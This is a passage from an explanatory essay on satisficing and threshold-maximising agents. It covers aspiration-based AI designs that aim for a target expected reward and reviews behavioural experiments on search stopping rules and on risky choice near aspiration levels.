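Exploring can still be dangerous because a bandit algorithm has to take an action to test it, whereas a person can reject an apartment without living in it. If an unfamiliar action could cause a disaster, an agent with an unattainable satisficing level would keep returning to it, even though the agent doesn't prefer variable rewards.

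### Making the average equal a target

Aspiration-based designs, such as the algorithm in *Aspiration-based designs 2*, give the agent a target for its expected total reward. The agent tries to make the expectation equal the target or fall within a set range, so it has no reason to push the expectation higher.

If one action's mean is below the target and another's is above it, the agent can choose between them at random. Suppose the target is 100. KEEP has a mean of 95 and LONG SHOT a mean of 200, so the agent can take KEEP with probability 20/21 and LONG SHOT with probability 1/21:

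(20/21) × 95 + (1/21) × 200 = 100.

This agent usually takes the safe 95 that every acceptability test rejects. It could also reach the target by taking GAMBLE with probability 10/17 and LONG SHOT with probability 7/17. Both mixtures have a mean of 100, but the agent gets nothing about 4 per cent of the time with the first and about 74 per cent of the time with the second. A lottery that pays 1,000,000 with probability 0.50005 and −1,000,000 otherwise also has a mean of exactly 100. The plan to mix an ice age with a runaway greenhouse effect likewise meets its target only on average.

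When a task takes several steps, the agent works out the lowest and highest expected totals each action could lead to. It then sets a target for each situation that might follow, so that the overall expectation stays at 100. The agent therefore has to calculate what a maximiser could achieve, although it doesn't aim for that itself.

Many policies meet the same target, so designers can add criteria for choosing among them. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* allows targets for several quantities at once, including the probabilities of particular events. A limit of 0.05 on the chance of ending with nothing would allow the mixture of KEEP and LONG SHOT and rule out the mixture of GAMBLE and LONG SHOT.

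The paper also proposes rules of thumb for safety. One keeps the agent close to a default policy, such as one learned from people, much as a quantilizer relies on its base distribution. Another makes the agent prefer actions that leave it less able to cause disorder later. Either rule could lead the agent to avoid the climate gamble.

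## How can the two kinds be told apart in behaviour?

Someone who picks SAFE, a guaranteed 100, may have compared every option or may have stopped at the first acceptable one. Picking GAMBLE, as a threshold maximiser typically does, isn't conclusive either, because a search satisficer that keeps lowering its required probability can also end up picking it.

Watching many final choices may not help to tell the two kinds apart. Lecture slides from Columbia University show why with two cases. In the first, a person always considers tea, then coffee, then juice, and finds only tea and coffee acceptable. This person takes tea whenever there is tea, coffee when there is coffee but no tea, and juice only when there is nothing else. Someone who compared all the drinks and liked tea best and juice least would make the same choices. In the second case, the order can change from one occasion to the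 next. Any set of choices is then consistent with satisficing, because every drink could be acceptable and the person could always have thought first of the one they took.

Repeated choices from the same list reveal a little more if the search order is random. Caplin and Dean (2011), in *Search, choice, and revealed preference*, point out that a search satisficer's choice will then vary when several options meet the threshold. When none do, the satisficer searches the whole list, and if it falls back on the best option it has seen, it will choose the same one every time.

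### Four changes to the options

A better method is to change one thing about the options and see whether the choice changes.

| Change | Search satisficer | Threshold maximiser |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder the options | May switch if more than one option passes | Doesn't switch, unless options tie |
| Add a more reliable option at the end of the list | Keeps its choice if an earlier option passes | Switches to the new option |
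| Change only payoffs below the aspiration level | May switch under the mean test, but not under the success-probability test | Doesn't switch |
| Raise the level until the safe option just misses it | Depends on the acceptability test and the relaxation rule | Switches to the option with the best chance of reaching the new level |

Suppose the aspiration level is 100, the required probability is 0.9, and BET pays 120 with probability 0.92 and otherwise nothing. If BET is the only option, a threshold maximiser takes it. So does a search satisficer, whether it uses the success-probability test (0.92 exceeds 0.9) or the mean test (110.4 exceeds 100). If we add SAFE at the end of the list, the threshold maximiser switches to SAFE but the search satisficer still stops at BET. If we then move SAFE to the front, the search satisficer takes SAFE too.

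If BET comes first again but its losing outcome is now −1,000,000, a search satisficer using the mean test rejects BET and goes on to SAFE, while one using the success-probability test still takes BET.

The guarantee test is harder to detect, because final choices can distinguish it from a threshold maximiser only when no option passes. That can happen if the level rises from 100 to 101, so that SAFE falls just short. The threshold maximiser then gives up SAFE for any bet that might reach 101, while a search satisficer's choice depends on which standard it relaxes, as it did with KEEP and GAMBLE.

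Reordering or adding options can show how an agent searches, but not what it is trying to achieve. In the secretary problem, for example, the employer's choice depends on the order of the candidates, even though the rule the employer follows is designed to maximise the chance of hiring the best one. Changing the losing payoffs or moving the level gives better evidence about the goal.

### Recording provisional choices

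Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, studied the search itself by recording what people would have chosen at each moment. They offered students amounts of money disguised as arithmetic written in words, like "nine minus four plus two minus one". A list had 10, 20 or 40 options, and every option on it took either three or seven operations to work out. The average value was about $4 and the maximum was $35, and the students saw the distribution of values beforehand.

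In an ordinary version of the task, 22 students had unlimited time, and only their final choices counted. They missed the best option in 7 per cent of rounds with 10 simple sums and in 65 per cent of rounds with 40 harder ones.

The main experiment had 76 students and 1,066 rounds. Each round began with a $0 option selected, and the student could switch to a different option at any time during the next two minutes. The payment depended on which option was selected at a random moment, which the student learned only afterwards. Students therefore had an incentive to keep the best option found so far selected at all times. In a survey after the experiment, 58 of the 76 said directly that they had always done so.

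If people work out the options one at a time and remember the best, each new selection should be worth more than the last. For almost 70 per cent of students, more than nine in ten selections fitted this pattern. Caplin and colleagues also compared each student with 1,000 simulations of the same number of random selections. Of the 76 students, 68 fitted the pattern better than at least 95 per cent of their simulations.

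They then estimated the value at which these 68 students stopped, assuming that all the students shared one such value for each type of list, with some random variation around it. A round counted as a stop only if the student submitted a choice while a better option remained, because a student who has already found the best option has nothing better to switch to.

| Options in the list | Stopping level, three operations | Stopping level, seven operations |
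|---|---|---|
| 10 | $9.54 | $6.36 |
| 20 | $11.18 | $9.95 |
| 40 | $15.54 | $10.84 |

A rule of continuing below these levels and stopping above them matched about 86 per cent of decisions when the sums were simple and 78 per cent when they were harder. Stopping at random would have matched 50 per cent.

Two other explanations did worse. The time of the last selection varied too much across rounds for students to have searched for a fixed time. Students who found a high value with their first selection stopped quickly, and those who switched most often took much longer. The other explanation is that students examined everything but made arithmetic mistakes. To fit the choices from 40 simple sums, the errors would need a standard deviation of $3.54, nearly as large as the average value of an option. Even then, the model predicted that students would miss the best option 25 per cent of the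 time, but they missed it 38 per cent.

Fifty-three per cent of the students tended to search from the top of the screen to the bottom, and they were less likely to find the best option when it was further down.

The students don't seem to have calculated the best stopping level. With a known distribution and a constant search cost, that level doesn't depend on the length of the list, but the students' levels were higher for longer lists. In the ordinary version of the task, the estimated levels for simple sums were $10.05 with 10 options and $16.38 with 40. For someone who cared only about average earnings, the lower level would be right if checking another sum took about 32 cents' worth of effort, and the higher one if it took about 6 cents' worth, yet the sums were equally hard in both lists. In the main experiment, later selections were less likely to count, so the best level would have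 fallen during each round. Caplin and colleagues found no evidence that the students' levels fell. They suggest that people may be using a rule of thumb, as Simon thought.

This is strong evidence that people search in sequence and stop when they find an option that reaches a certain level, but it doesn't show their attitudes to gambles, because every option had one fixed value. It also doesn't rule out that they had a threshold maximiser's goal. An agent that only wanted to be sure of at least $12 would also stop on finding a sum worth $13, because looking further couldn't improve its chance of success.

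### Choosing between gambles near a target

In *Translation of Gambles and Aspiration Level Effects in Risky Choice Behavior*, Payne, Laughhunn and Crum (1980) gave people risky options but nothing to search for. They showed participants two gambles with the same mean, then raised or lowered every outcome by the same amount. If a person's target stays at zero, subtracting $30 from every outcome is like raising the target by $30.

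In one of their pairs, which I will call WIDE and NARROW here, each gamble had three possible outcomes. The probabilities are in brackets.

| Change | WIDE | NARROW | Chose WIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add $30 | $74 (0.5), $30 (0.1), −$25 (0.4) | $40 (0.3), $30 (0.5), $15 (0.2) | 17% |
| None | $44 (0.5), $0 (0.1), −$55 (0.4) | $10 (0.3), $0 (0.5), −$15 (0.2) | 37% |
| Subtract $30 | $14 (0.5), −$30 (0.1), −$85 (0.4) | −$20 (0.3), −$30 (0.5), −$45 (0.2) | 67% |

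A threshold maximiser with a level of zero would choose NARROW in the top row, where it is certain to succeed, and WIDE in the bottom row, where NARROW is certain to fail. Most of the 30 students in this experiment made the same choices. Across eight such pairs, the share choosing the gamble like WIDE rose from 23 per cent after an addition to 67 per cent after a subtraction. Choices showed little sign of reversing in pairs where neither gamble ended up entirely above or below zero.

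In a second experiment, 30 of 42 students switched on one pair of gambles and 33 on another, all in the predicted direction. In the third, 84 managers at European firms saw amounts in units of $100,000 and were told that their decisions would be judged against a return of zero. Their share rose from 35 to 66 per cent. The three experiments produced 660 comparisons between a choice after an addition and the same person's choice after a subtraction. People switched as predicted in 319, switched the other way in 42, and didn't switch in 299.

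So a target affects risky choices, but many people didn't behave like threshold maximisers with a level of zero, who would have switched every time. Those who did switch may still have cared how much they could lose. Payne and colleagues discuss a model by Peter Fishburn that measures risk as the average of each shortfall raised to a power α. If α is 0, only the chance of failure counts, and if α is 1, the measure is the expected shortfall. In the bottom row of the table, WIDE is less risky than NARROW for any α below about 0.77, so someone could give some weight to the size of a loss and still choose WIDE. Prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and tend to seek risk when facing losses, can also explain the switch without a threshold payoff.

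Ten of the students thought aloud as they chose. Many noticed early whether a gamble offered only gains or only losses, but they also considered the amounts. One saw that WIDE offered the only chance of winning in the bottom row but turned it down because $14 wasn't enough to offset a possible loss of $85.

The choices don't rule out a search satisficer either. In the top row, only NARROW passes the guarantee test. In the bottom row, neither gamble passes, and an agent that then settled for a 0.5 chance of success would take WIDE. The students in the first experiment also had no money at stake, since they received an hourly wage or course credit whatever they chose.

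Other studies have used rewards to create a target. In *Risk Preference and Aspiration Level*, participants with a low target won $2 if their chosen lotteries averaged at least $80, while with a high target only the two largest winners received prizes. Slightly more than half of the 89 participants became more cautious with the low target and sought risk with the high one, and the rest didn't respond. Aristidou, Giga and colleagues (2025), in *Aspirational utility and investment behavior*, promised a donation to a charity of the participant's choice if winnings passed a threshold. When the threshold was close, demand rose for gambles with a good chance of a small gain and a small chance of a large loss. When it was further away, demand rose for long shots. But in both studies the rewards themselves jump at the target, so even someone who simply wanted the prize or the donation would have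 reason to gamble for it.

### Looking for a jump

A threshold should also show up as a jump in how much people value a lottery when one of its outcomes crosses the level. In the model of Diecidue and Van De Ven, the value of a lottery is

V = Σ pᵢ v(xᵢ) + a × P(success) − b × P(failure).

Here pᵢ is the probability of outcome xᵢ, v(xᵢ) is its ordinary value, and a and b are the extra weights on succeeding and failing. If every outcome counts as either a success or a failure, P(failure) is 1 − P(success), and the formula becomes

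V = Σ pᵢ v(xᵢ) + (a + b) × P(success) − b.

The final −b is the same for every lottery, so it doesn't affect the choice. The sum a + b is the bonus J from the earlier examples. Moving an outcome with probability 0.25 from just below the level to just above it should raise the lottery's value by about (a + b)/4, however small the move.

Diecidue, Levy and van de Ven (2015), in *No aspiration to win?*, looked for such a jump at zero in two experiments. They varied the number of outcomes and used both round and awkward probabilities, in case people pay more attention to the chance of winning when a lottery is complicated. They found no support for an aspiration level at zero with either simple or complex lotteries. The overall results fitted prospect theory, but they would also fit a population whose aspiration levels differ. If levels were spread evenly from −50 to 50, for example, moving an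 outcome from −1 to 1 would cross the aspiration level of only 2 per cent of people.

*Do people care about loss probabilities?* (Zeisberger, 2022) did find an effect at zero. In one experiment, 141 students chose between two lotteries with four equally likely outcomes, and one student in 20 played for real money. The first lottery paid −45, 0.50, 1 or 52 euros, and the second −40, −1, −0.50 or 56. The second had a higher mean, 3.63 against 2.13 euros, and a slightly smaller variance, but three of its four outcomes were losses, compared with one in the first. Even so, 68.8 per cent chose the first. For someone who valued every euro equally, a + b would have to exceed 3 euros to justify this choice.

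Zeisberger then changed the small outcomes so that the two lotteries were equally likely to lose money. The share choosing the first lottery fell to 41.8 per cent when both lost three times in four, and to 51.1 per cent when both lost once in four. The share fell even though the gap between the means had narrowed from 1.50 to about 0.63 euros, which made the first lottery relatively more attractive.

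The type of task may explain why the two studies disagree. Zeisberger notes that the 2015 experiments elicited certainty equivalents, the sure amounts people consider as good as each lottery. Counting the losses is an easy way to choose between two lotteries, but it helps less in pricing one. If the task does explain the disagreement, the apparent threshold could come partly from how people simplify a choice, and it would be a mistake to treat it as a fixed feature of their goals.

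### What evidence would settle it?

Classifying an agent requires evidence about both its search and its attitude to risk. The studies of car dealers provided evidence about search, and the studies of juncos provided evidence about attitude to risk. Similarly, some of the laboratory experiments test search and others test attitude to risk.

A full search record shows which options the agent examined, in what order, and what it knew about each when it stopped. *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data* (Dean, 2017) gives two predictions for such records. A search satisficer should choose the last option it examined, unless it has examined them all, and it should be less likely to continue when the best option so far is better. An agent that often goes back to an earlier option after examining more doesn't fit the simple stopping rule. However, *Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice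 under Time Pressure* (Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues, 2011) tracked people's eye movements and found that participants' stopping rule combined features of satisficing and optimal search.

An experiment could first use sums with fixed values to estimate a person's stopping level, as Caplin and colleagues did. The same person would then search through lotteries set around that level, one at a time. If the level was $12, the list might include a certain $11 and a 0.3 chance of $12 with nothing otherwise. Someone who examined the whole list, chose the gamble over the $11, and stuck with it when the losing outcome became much worse would be behaving like a threshold maximiser. Someone who took the first lottery with a 0.9 chance of reaching $12, even though a better one came later, would be a search satisficer using the success-probability test. The payment should equal the outcome, so that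 the rewards don't create another threshold.

Artificial agents are easier to test in one respect, because a researcher can often restart an agent from the same state and change a single option. But a record of the agent's visible actions may miss most of its search. A planning program that scores 10,000 plans internally and proposes only the one most likely to succeed would look like an agent that accepted the first plan it considered. To tell the difference, the researcher would need a record of the plans it rejected and the scores it used to compare plans.
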